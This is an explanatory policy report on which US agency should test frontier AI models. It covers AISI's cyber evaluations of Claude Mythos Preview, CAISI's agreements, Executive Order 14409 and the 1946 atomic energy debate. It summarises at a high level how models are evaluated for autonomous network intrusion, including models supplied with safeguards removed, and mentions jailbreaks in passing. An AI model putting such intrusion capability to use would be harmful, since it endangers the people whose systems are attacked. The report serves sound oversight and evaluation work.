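# Civilian or security agency: who should evaluate frontier AI

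## What does it mean to put an agency in charge of testing frontier AI?

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of the most capable AI models, often before their release, to find out what dangerous things they can do. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so a model can drop out of the class when newer ones surpass it. Evaluators look mainly for skills that would help someone break into computers or make biological or chemical weapons. The companies that build the models run these tests, and governments now do too. Governments have to choose between a security agency, meaning a military or intelligence body, and a civilian agency, meaning any other government body, to do the testing. The United States faced a similar choice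 over atomic energy in 1945–46 and over encryption from the 1970s on.

### One test from start to finish

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), Anthropic did so because it feared misuse of the model's ability to find previously unknown security flaws in software and build working attacks that exploit them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a civilian body in the government's science and technology department, got access to the model and tested it.

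AISI's testers began with capture-the-flag exercises, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In these exercises, the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag", usually a short piece of text, which proves that it broke in. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

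Such exercises check one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates the control systems of an industrial plant. But it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it can attack industrial controls.

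AISI then had to interpret the scores. It concluded that Mythos Preview can, on its own, attack small and weakly defended company systems once someone has given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. It published the scores with these reservations and advised businesses to keep up with security updates and access controls.

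The result was soon out of date. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three out of ten.

### The four powers

An agency in charge of testing a frontier AI model has custody of its evaluation, which means it has the power to access the model, choose the tests and thresholds, issue the official finding, and decide whether to publish. AISI exercised all four powers over Mythos Preview, though it had access only because Anthropic agreed.

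That agreement can lapse. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later kept another model, Mythos 5.1, out of British pre-release testing, although AISI had tested its predecessor. Access also takes several forms. An agency might use a model through a service the company controls, install a copy inside a government system, or, as Defense One adds, receive access to test the security of classified networks. An evaluator using the company's service depends on the company to keep the connection open and on the rest of the government not to disrupt it. For example, parts of the National Security Agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls.

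An agency's choice of tests can determine what it finds. AISI caps each attempt at its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years. It concedes that the cap understates what the models can do. Without the cap, though, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate its main measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. If a government gave extra scrutiny to models that scored above a threshold, fewer models would cross it with the cap in place, so whoever set the cap would also be deciding which models get that scrutiny.

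The official finding is the statement the government stands behind, and writing it takes judgment as well as arithmetic. When CAISI, the American civilian testing centre, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it wrote that the model "probably" had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model (one whose inner settings anyone can download) at the time of its release, but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Someone chose the word "probably" after weighing the benchmark scores, and someone more senior could choose a different word.

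An agency can lose the power to publish while keeping the other three. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about press reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let the centre continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish it (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If there was a halt, it was partial or temporary, because in July the centre and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

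Different agencies can hold different powers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the British counterparts of the National Security Agency have access to Mythos through AISI, so in that case the intelligence service depends on the civilian body for access. American practice gives the security agency more power. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), three agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models cross the threshold, and the civilian standards institute is only consulted. The question of who is in charge of testing may therefore have four answers, and an agency that runs every test has little control if another agency declares the results.

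### The agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, is the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It writes standards and guidelines, most of them voluntary, and has no general power to compel companies. Its AI testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the September 2026 presidential order that told all departments to make that substitution. The centre's job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security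 risks, working with the military and intelligence agencies on methods. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. It intercepts foreign communications and protects classified and military networks. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical staff in government, says the NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent.

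The NSA has a dual mission of exploiting weaknesses in technology and getting them fixed. Current and former officials told The New York Times, whose reporting Defense One summarises, that the agency was using the Mythos model to test the defences of US military networks and was also evaluating how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. When US and foreign networks run the same product, the agency has reason both to repair a newly found flaw at home and to exploit it abroad, but repairing it everywhere would end its use abroad. This conflict affects whether outsiders should believe what the agency tells them about a product.

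The Energy Department's three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are not clearly either civilian or security agencies. The department is civilian and contractors run the laboratories, but the laboratories design nuclear weapons and much of their work is secret. They have classified facilities and long experience with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and Horizon names them as possible sites for classified AI evaluation. A testing programme there would be formally civilian, but to an outsider it might look much like one at the NSA.

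The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends most of the civilian federal government's computers and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Its work is similar to the NSA's defensive work, but it does not spy. It is also short of staff. Horizon reported in June 2026 that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that CISA did not have Mythos in April, when the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre already did.

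### Classification, dual use, trust and capture

The government classifies information, formally restricting access to it, when it judges that its release would harm national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see the material, and leaking it can be a crime. There is a reasonable case for classifying AI tests. A published set of hacking problems may end up in the next model's training data, which would make that model's score less meaningful, and some problems would reveal how the government conducts cyberattacks or defends against them. But classification disadvantages the people affected by the results. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA will label models through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Civilian agencies can work much more openly.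 NIST, for example, has released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user, for public comment until February 22, 2027. However, an agency can also withhold unclassified results to protect trade secrets or because its superiors tell it to.

A dual-use technology serves both peaceful and military ends or, in a looser sense common in AI, both helpful and harmful ones. AISI applies the term to hacking ability, because attackers and the people who repair flaws use the same skill to find them. Congress or a president could end an agency's dual mission by moving half the work elsewhere, but the technology would remain dual-use whoever held it.

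Developers and the public need to trust a testing agency for different reasons. A developer that hands over an unreleased model trusts the agency to protect it from theft and keep its secrets from competitors. The public, Congress and foreign governments need to trust that the agency's evaluation is competent and honest. Budd has developers in mind when he calls NIST's experts a trusted resource for AI innovators, and Horizon notes that OpenAI and others argued for putting evaluation under a civilian agency. These kinds of trust can conflict, because an agency that never publishes its findings may reassure a nervous company but give everyone else no basis for judging its work.

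Capture means steering an agency's decisions toward the interest of a company, another agency or a political patron and away from its public task. The textbook case is a regulator that comes to serve the industry it oversees. A civilian centre that relies on a security agency for expertise may also end up adopting that agency's priorities. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group hostile to the present administration, worries about political capture and gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family has invested. To prove capture, one has to show that an outside interest changed the decision, not just that a finding was mistaken or unwelcome.

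### Why atomic energy and encryption

People who argue about which agency should be in charge of AI usually cite one of two American precedents, atomic energy or encryption. Atomic energy is the clearest case of a country deciding, in open political debate, whether soldiers or civilians should control a new and dangerous dual-use technology. The Army had run the wartime bomb project, and in 1946 Congress gave the work to a civilian commission. Encryption is a closer institutional match. From the 1970s on, the civilian body in that dispute was the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, and the security agency was the NSA.

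Testing a private company's product before its sale was not the central task in either history. The atomic commission owned the fissile material and the plants and had the weapons made itself, so it always had access. The encryption case is closer, because IBM designed the cipher and the NSA examined it before the Bureau adopted it as a federal standard. But IBM had offered the design for that purpose, and the published standard stayed the same for decades and could be studied by anyone. A company may decline to share its frontier model, and the version that AISI tested in April had a stronger successor by May.

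## Who tests frontier AI for the United States government today?

Two federal programmes test frontier models, and both are voluntary for companies. CAISI, the civilian centre at NIST, runs unclassified tests under agreements that it began signing in 2024. The other programme began in the summer of 2026 under Executive Order 14409. It is classified and covers only hacking ability, and the NSA's director makes its official determination. Since October, a White House task force has also been negotiating safety commitments with the companies. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, chairs the task force, which has announced no tests of its own.

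### The civilian centre, 2024 to May 2026

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST was to receive each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 also required developers to tell the government when they were building advanced models and to share their test results with the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the centre has since depended on what companies agree to show it.

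Security agencies took part in the civilian programme almost from the start. In November 2024 the institute founded a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to jointly devise tests and assess risks, and to carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The subjects included nuclear and biological weapons, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. The civilian institute chaired the taskforce, and the NSA was one of several contributors. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

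After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, the civilian centre renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit his directives. It also became the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. On May 5, 2026, it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers learn little about whether a model could help with an attack if it refuses to. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

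### The dispute of May 2026

The announcement disappeared from NIST's website within days, on Friday, May 8, and on the following Monday its link showed only an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later led to the centre's general site. Removing the page did not by itself cancel the agreements, and NIST still lists voluntary agreements with developers among the centre's tasks.

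That same Monday, the Washington Post's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reported that the administration was "sharply split" over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. One source called the dispute a "knife fight". The Office of the National Cyber Director, a small White House office that coordinates policy on computer security, had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected, pointing out that CAISI had already built an evaluation system and hired specialists with advanced degrees. The Post's account, which MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026) quotes at length, attributes the removal of the page to sentiment inside the White House. All of this comes from anonymous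 sources, though anyone could check that the page was gone.

The officials disagreed about how strict testing should be as well as which agency should control it. Commerce had been promoting American AI companies against Chinese ones, and the Post's reporters thought that intelligence agencies might scrutinize new models more closely. Some intelligence officials wanted testing to be mandatory. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government might clear models the way the Food and Drug Administration clears drugs. Within hours, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* counts the pro-industry officials as a third faction, alongside Commerce and the intelligence agencies.

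Lawfare, a publication on national security law, saw some merit in the proposal for an intelligence centre because the intelligence agencies know a great deal about hacking and AI, but it said CAISI had a head start. Several people familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026) that the NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos. The disagreement and preparations for Trump's summit in China delayed the federal response for weeks, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

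### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2. It moved the formal decision about dangerous hacking ability to a security agency, but created no centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The relevant text is in section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register.

The section gave the Treasury Department, the NSA (acting for the Secretary of War) and CISA (acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security) 60 days, until August 1, to set up the programme. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's assistant for science and technology; and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. NIST was therefore only an adviser on the new tests, despite CAISI's experience. Treasury is an odd choice to help set up the programme. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration,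 says in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the department understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's work on AI risks.

Clause (a) requires the three agencies to develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director must then make "such a determination", which could grammatically mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a given model has passed it, or both. On any reading, the director has the final say over which models are covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. NIST, the civilian standards agency, has an advisory role in developing the process but is not on this second list, so the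 director need not consult it on the determination. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government decides whether a company learns how its model did.

The category depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's mandate includes biological and chemical weapons, but its results do not lead to a comparable official designation.

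Under clause (b), the agencies design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help the government choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners, and the public release may be later still. While the government has the model, rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property are supposed to protect the developer.

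An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected that draft because he feared it would stifle innovation, and David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. The order does not specify what happens if the testers have not finished by then. A developer could apparently go ahead with the release, though it might fear the consequences.

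Under clause (c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. The government cannot use the order to demand a model from a company that chooses not to take part. Bills in Congress would go further and require tests of certain models before release. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company cannot use it to appeal if it thinks the NSA's director has misjudged its model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money, and that coverage could also have gaps if the criteria are narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

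The four powers of custody therefore have different holders in the two programmes:

| Power | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer grants it before or after release | The developer grants it for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Choice of tests and thresholds | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the test and threshold; NIST advises |
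| Official finding | CAISI | The NSA's director |
| Decision to publish | CAISI, subject to instructions from the White House | The government, which may share results with developers and researchers |

Under the order, "the Federal Government" will get access to the model, but the agency that will hold it isn't named. The order would therefore allow CAISI to take part, but it would also allow the NSA to do everything itself.

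### June 2026

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), which deals mainly with the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the military and intelligence agencies to work with industry so that their staff can use the most advanced models. The Department of War had already made agreements with eight AI companies in May to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Security agencies can therefore obtain frontier models as customers, whatever happens to the voluntary testing framework.

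NSPM-11 also gives the NSA's AI Security Center a role in protecting data centres and AI technology, alongside the departments of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Their work with companies may include joint testing. This work is meant to secure AI systems, which is a different task from finding out what a malicious user could do with a model, although the same staff might well be good at both.

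On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names one of those officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. His office had proposed the intelligence centre in May and, according to Horizon, reportedly led much of the drafting of the order. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep evaluating models for internal use. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman gave the Journal only a general reply, that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

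The centre affected by the halt had completed more than 40 evaluations by May but had published only a few. These included joint reports with Britain's AISI on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Publishing results for unreleased models could have disclosed a company's plans.

The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, appeared after June 9. Lutnick announced on X that his team had found Kimi K3 weaker than leading American models on key tests. If the halt was partial, it may have covered only American companies' models. The two reports show that the administration was willing to let the centre publish about foreign competitors. NIST also began a separate public project that month, the AI Technology Evaluation, which is to provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas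 (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

The Commerce Department also controls exports of sensitive technology, through its Bureau of Industry and Security. On June 12 the bureau directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center says the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The ban forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, according to KEYT, a California television station.

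The directive came ten days after the order, before the classified test could have existed. The government therefore did not need a finding from either programme to stop a model, and the power it used belonged to a civilian department. The directive also raises doubts about how "voluntary" testing is. In February the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against the use of its models in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge held that designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the export directive, but a developer deciding whether to join the NSA's programme could reasonably consider both episodes.

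### The classified programme since August

By late August the programme was under way. Defense One reported that the NSA had a key role, though the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The framework was still secret on September 9, when 28 organizations asked Trump to release it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was the first to sign their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026). Other signatories included Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left.

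In the letter, the groups accepted that some portions of the framework may need to stay confidential, but they wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure, and how it operates. They warned that sharing the document only with the largest companies could help those companies shape the rules and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Outsiders could tell that a testing programme existed, but they could not check how many developers had joined or whether the NSA's director had designated any model. CAISI's programme is easier to observe because the centre's mandate, its partners and some of its reports are public.

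### The September accord and the task force

On September 29, the day of the order that turned CAISI into CAISSI, the White House presented an accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. Joining the accord does not commit a company to a testing agreement with CAISI, or vice versa. Microsoft made a testing agreement with CAISI in May but did not sign the accord, and Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but had not appeared in CAISI's announcements of 2024 and May 2026.

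On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The next day DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was taking over the White House's work on AI. Commerce had kept Clayton's office from getting an evaluation centre in the spring, but he was now in charge of all AI policy, including economic questions. The civilian centre, CAISSI, also moved closer to the White House. Its staff were reporting informally to an office there, according to a November Associated Press story carried by PBS News (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

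The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

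Clayton and Cairncross run the group that deals with the accord. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force's leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Officials would learn from such a system about problems a company had noticed, whereas an evaluation can find a dangerous ability before anyone has used it.

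The accord's four commitments had no dates until December 3, when the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. The White House published them that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

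Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes it as "nonbinding". A company that misses a date faces no clear penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), and the White House has not defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor. The auditors would work for the companies they audit, and would not be civilian officials or intelligence officers. They have no deadline for completing an audit, and a company can meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined a model.

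## Why was atomic energy given to a civilian commission in 1946?

When the Second World War ended, the Army controlled the whole American atomic programme through the Manhattan Engineer District, which had built the bomb under General Leslie Groves. On October 9, 1945, Secretary of War Robert Patterson told a House committee that atomic energy was too big for any one government agency and that his department wanted to be relieved of it, according to a photograph caption at the Truman Library (1945). Congress therefore considered two bills, each to set up a new commission. Members argued over how much say serving officers should have in the commission and how much of the science should stay secret. The advocates of civilian control kept officers off the commission, but the same law allowed the death penalty for leaking atomic secrets.

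### The War Department's bill

Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and the lawyer William Marbury drafted the first atomic energy bill for the War Department in the summer of 1945. On July 19, three days after the first atomic bomb test, they discussed it with the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy. According to the committee's minutes (1945), the draft provided for nine commissioners, including two Army and two Navy officers.

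Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted only civilians on the commission. Royall answered that atomic energy was mainly a military field and that Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected this. George Harrison, who chaired the meeting, thought the military did not need the seats. The draft already included a military board, and Congress could let the president hand the whole field to the armed forces in a war or emergency.

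The committee wanted to pay commissioners by the day because it thought salaries would expose them to political pressure. A part-time commissioner who earns a living elsewhere can more easily defy a president, but has less time to supervise staff. An administrator and a deputy would run the programme from day to day. Groves did not want the administrator to need the commission's approval for individual decisions, so the administrator would have had most of the practical control.

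Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on October 3. The May-Johnson bill kept the part-time commission and allowed serving military officers to sit on it or hold the two administrators' posts. Anyone who broke its security rules faced up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reproduces an Energy Department history.

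The bill's supporters had a good practical case for passing it quickly. Even at the end of 1946, after many wartime staff had left, the Manhattan District had more than 5,000 employees and its contractors had more than 50,000, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's first report to Congress (1947). Until a law passed, nobody could tell these people who would be in charge of their work. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. In October, Bush and Conant supported a bill that still admitted the officers they had wanted to exclude in July. Three leading physicists of the wartime project, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, also found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. At that point they preferred passing a flawed law soon to waiting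 a long time for a better one.

The supporters could also point to a case in which secrecy had worked, although physicists had imposed it before the Army was involved. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how Leo Szilard and other scientists in the United States began in 1939 to press their colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission. One paper withheld in 1940 showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

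### The scientists' movement

The bill nevertheless caused an uproar in the laboratories. According to the American Physical Society (APS), Chicago scientists telegraphed Los Alamos, Oak Ridge researchers called New York, and the debate was fiercest at Los Alamos. Many at Chicago and Oak Ridge thought the War Department had designed the bill to keep military control over nuclear research, which they had put up with during the war but saw no justification for in peacetime. The speed of the process also counted against the bill. The published record of the House Military Affairs Committee's hearings, *Atomic energy* (1945), covers only two days, October 9 and 18.

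The scientists who founded the movement's main organization, later called the Federation of American Scientists, argued that there was "no secret to be kept". According to the historian Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they reasoned that Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature as American ones, so secrecy would at best slow the Soviets slightly. It would also seriously hamper American scientists, who needed to read and criticize each other's work.

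Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, tested the claim. In the autumn of 1945 they read the published research on fission and the government's official history of the project, and tried to deduce the rest. They managed to describe implosion, in which a bomb compresses its core from all sides until a runaway chain reaction begins. The Nagasaki bomb had used this method, and even the word was still secret. When they submitted the manuscript for review in 1946, a Manhattan District official accused them of having seen secret reports. William Stephens, who led the group, replied that "implosion" was in the dictionary. Groves insisted that they drop the section on bomb design, and they agreed.

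The episode supports the scientists' argument about principles better than their argument about bombs. A few outsiders had found the central idea within months, but the wartime project had needed large scientific resources to make implosion work, and the manuscript would not have given anyone those resources. Groves's office said it preferred that potential enemies work the idea out for themselves, and did not claim that they couldn't.

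The scientists had firmer evidence that secrecy slowed research. During the war Groves had enforced compartmentalization, the rule that people learn only what they need for their own task. Quist reports that the rule significantly delayed the work in at least one instance, and that it allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at an Oak Ridge plant. However, the civilian scientists running the government's defence research had already adopted compartmentalization in 1940, partly to convince the armed forces that academics could keep a secret. A civilian body that depends on the military's confidence may therefore be as secretive as the military, and the scientists of 1945 gave this possibility little weight.

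Their campaign was effective for its size. The Federation had a small Washington office and one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but it won the support of the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large labour federation. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported in 1945 that some scientists even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. After a flood of protests from the scientists, the House committee began to overhaul the May-Johnson bill. In December it reported out a new version, H.R. 4566, and its report, *Atomic energy act of 1945*, included dissenting views from some members. By then the bill had little chance of passing, because Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, had held it up in the Senate and Truman had withdrawn his support.

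### The McMahon bill

Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, used the delay to persuade the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, and he became its chairman. Its scientific adviser was Edward Condon (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945), a physicist who had just become director of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. After several weeks of hearings, McMahon introduced his own bill on December 20.

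The table compares the two bills with the law that Congress eventually passed.

| Provision | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time | Five, full-time | Five, full-time |
| Serving officers | Could be commissioners, administrator or deputy | Had no seats on the commission | Had no seats, but one headed the division for military applications |
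| Armed forces' influence | Through officers in those posts | Small | Through a liaison committee that could appeal to the president |
| Information | Broad secrecy rules | Basic science free, related technical information restricted | Nearly everything restricted until the commission released it |

McMahon's bill came closest to what the scientists wanted in its treatment of information. It would have let anyone publish "basic scientific information" and given the commission control only over "related technical information". But the two were hard to separate. For example, the probability that a neutron will split a uranium nucleus is basic physics, but a bomb designer needs it to calculate how much uranium a bomb requires.

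Groves opposed the bill, according to Atomic Archive, partly because he thought its security provisions were too weak and the military's role too small. He also wanted part-time commissioners, because he thought more eminent people would serve if they could keep their other jobs. This was a serious point in 1946, when the people who knew most about atomic energy had universities and companies to go back to. But a part-time commission would again have left the daily decisions to its staff.

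Truman sided with McMahon. In a letter of February 2, 1946, he wrote that the commission should consist "exclusively of civilians", though he would not disqualify former officers. He called the exclusion of serving officers an established American principle, written into statutes since 1870.

### The spy case and the Vandenberg amendment

In the same month, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September and exposed agents seeking atomic information. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Liminal 1946* (2013), also by Wellerstein, places the revelation in February and the bill's main security additions in April. Many in Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 could protect atomic secrets, and the news reinforced those doubts, according to Quist.

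The spy case was weak evidence against civilian control. The agents had worked while the Army ran the bomb project and Groves enforced compartmentalization, so the leaks could hardly show that civilians would be worse at preventing them. The leaks did show that the Soviet Union was trying to get American secrets, and that was enough for most senators. According to TIME's *All Over Again*, McMahon's committee agreed after five months of argument that the United States should keep the secret, whatever the scientists said, and was divided mainly over whether civilians or the military should guard it.

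Vandenberg proposed a compromise that left the commission to civilians but attached a military committee to it. His first version, in March, would have let the officers look into anything they judged to affect the common defence and security. It provoked a second wave of public protest, and in April the senators narrowed the committee's remit to "military applications". The result was the Military Liaison Committee, whose powers are set out in section 2(c) of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

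The Secretaries of War and the Navy chose the committee's members. The commission had to consult the committee and keep it fully informed on every matter that the committee itself considered related to military applications. These matters included making and storing bombs, allocating material for military research and controlling information about weapons. If the committee thought that an action or failure to act by the commission was bad for the armed forces, it could complain to the two secretaries. Either secretary could then take the complaint to the president, whose decision was final.

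The armed forces had no vote or veto, but they had a right to be kept informed and could appeal. The President, an elected civilian, made the final decision on an appeal. The possibility of an appeal also gave the commissioners a reason to settle disagreements with the officers before a cabinet secretary complained to the President. NIST, as an adviser under Executive Order 14409, has no comparable right to be kept informed or to appeal.

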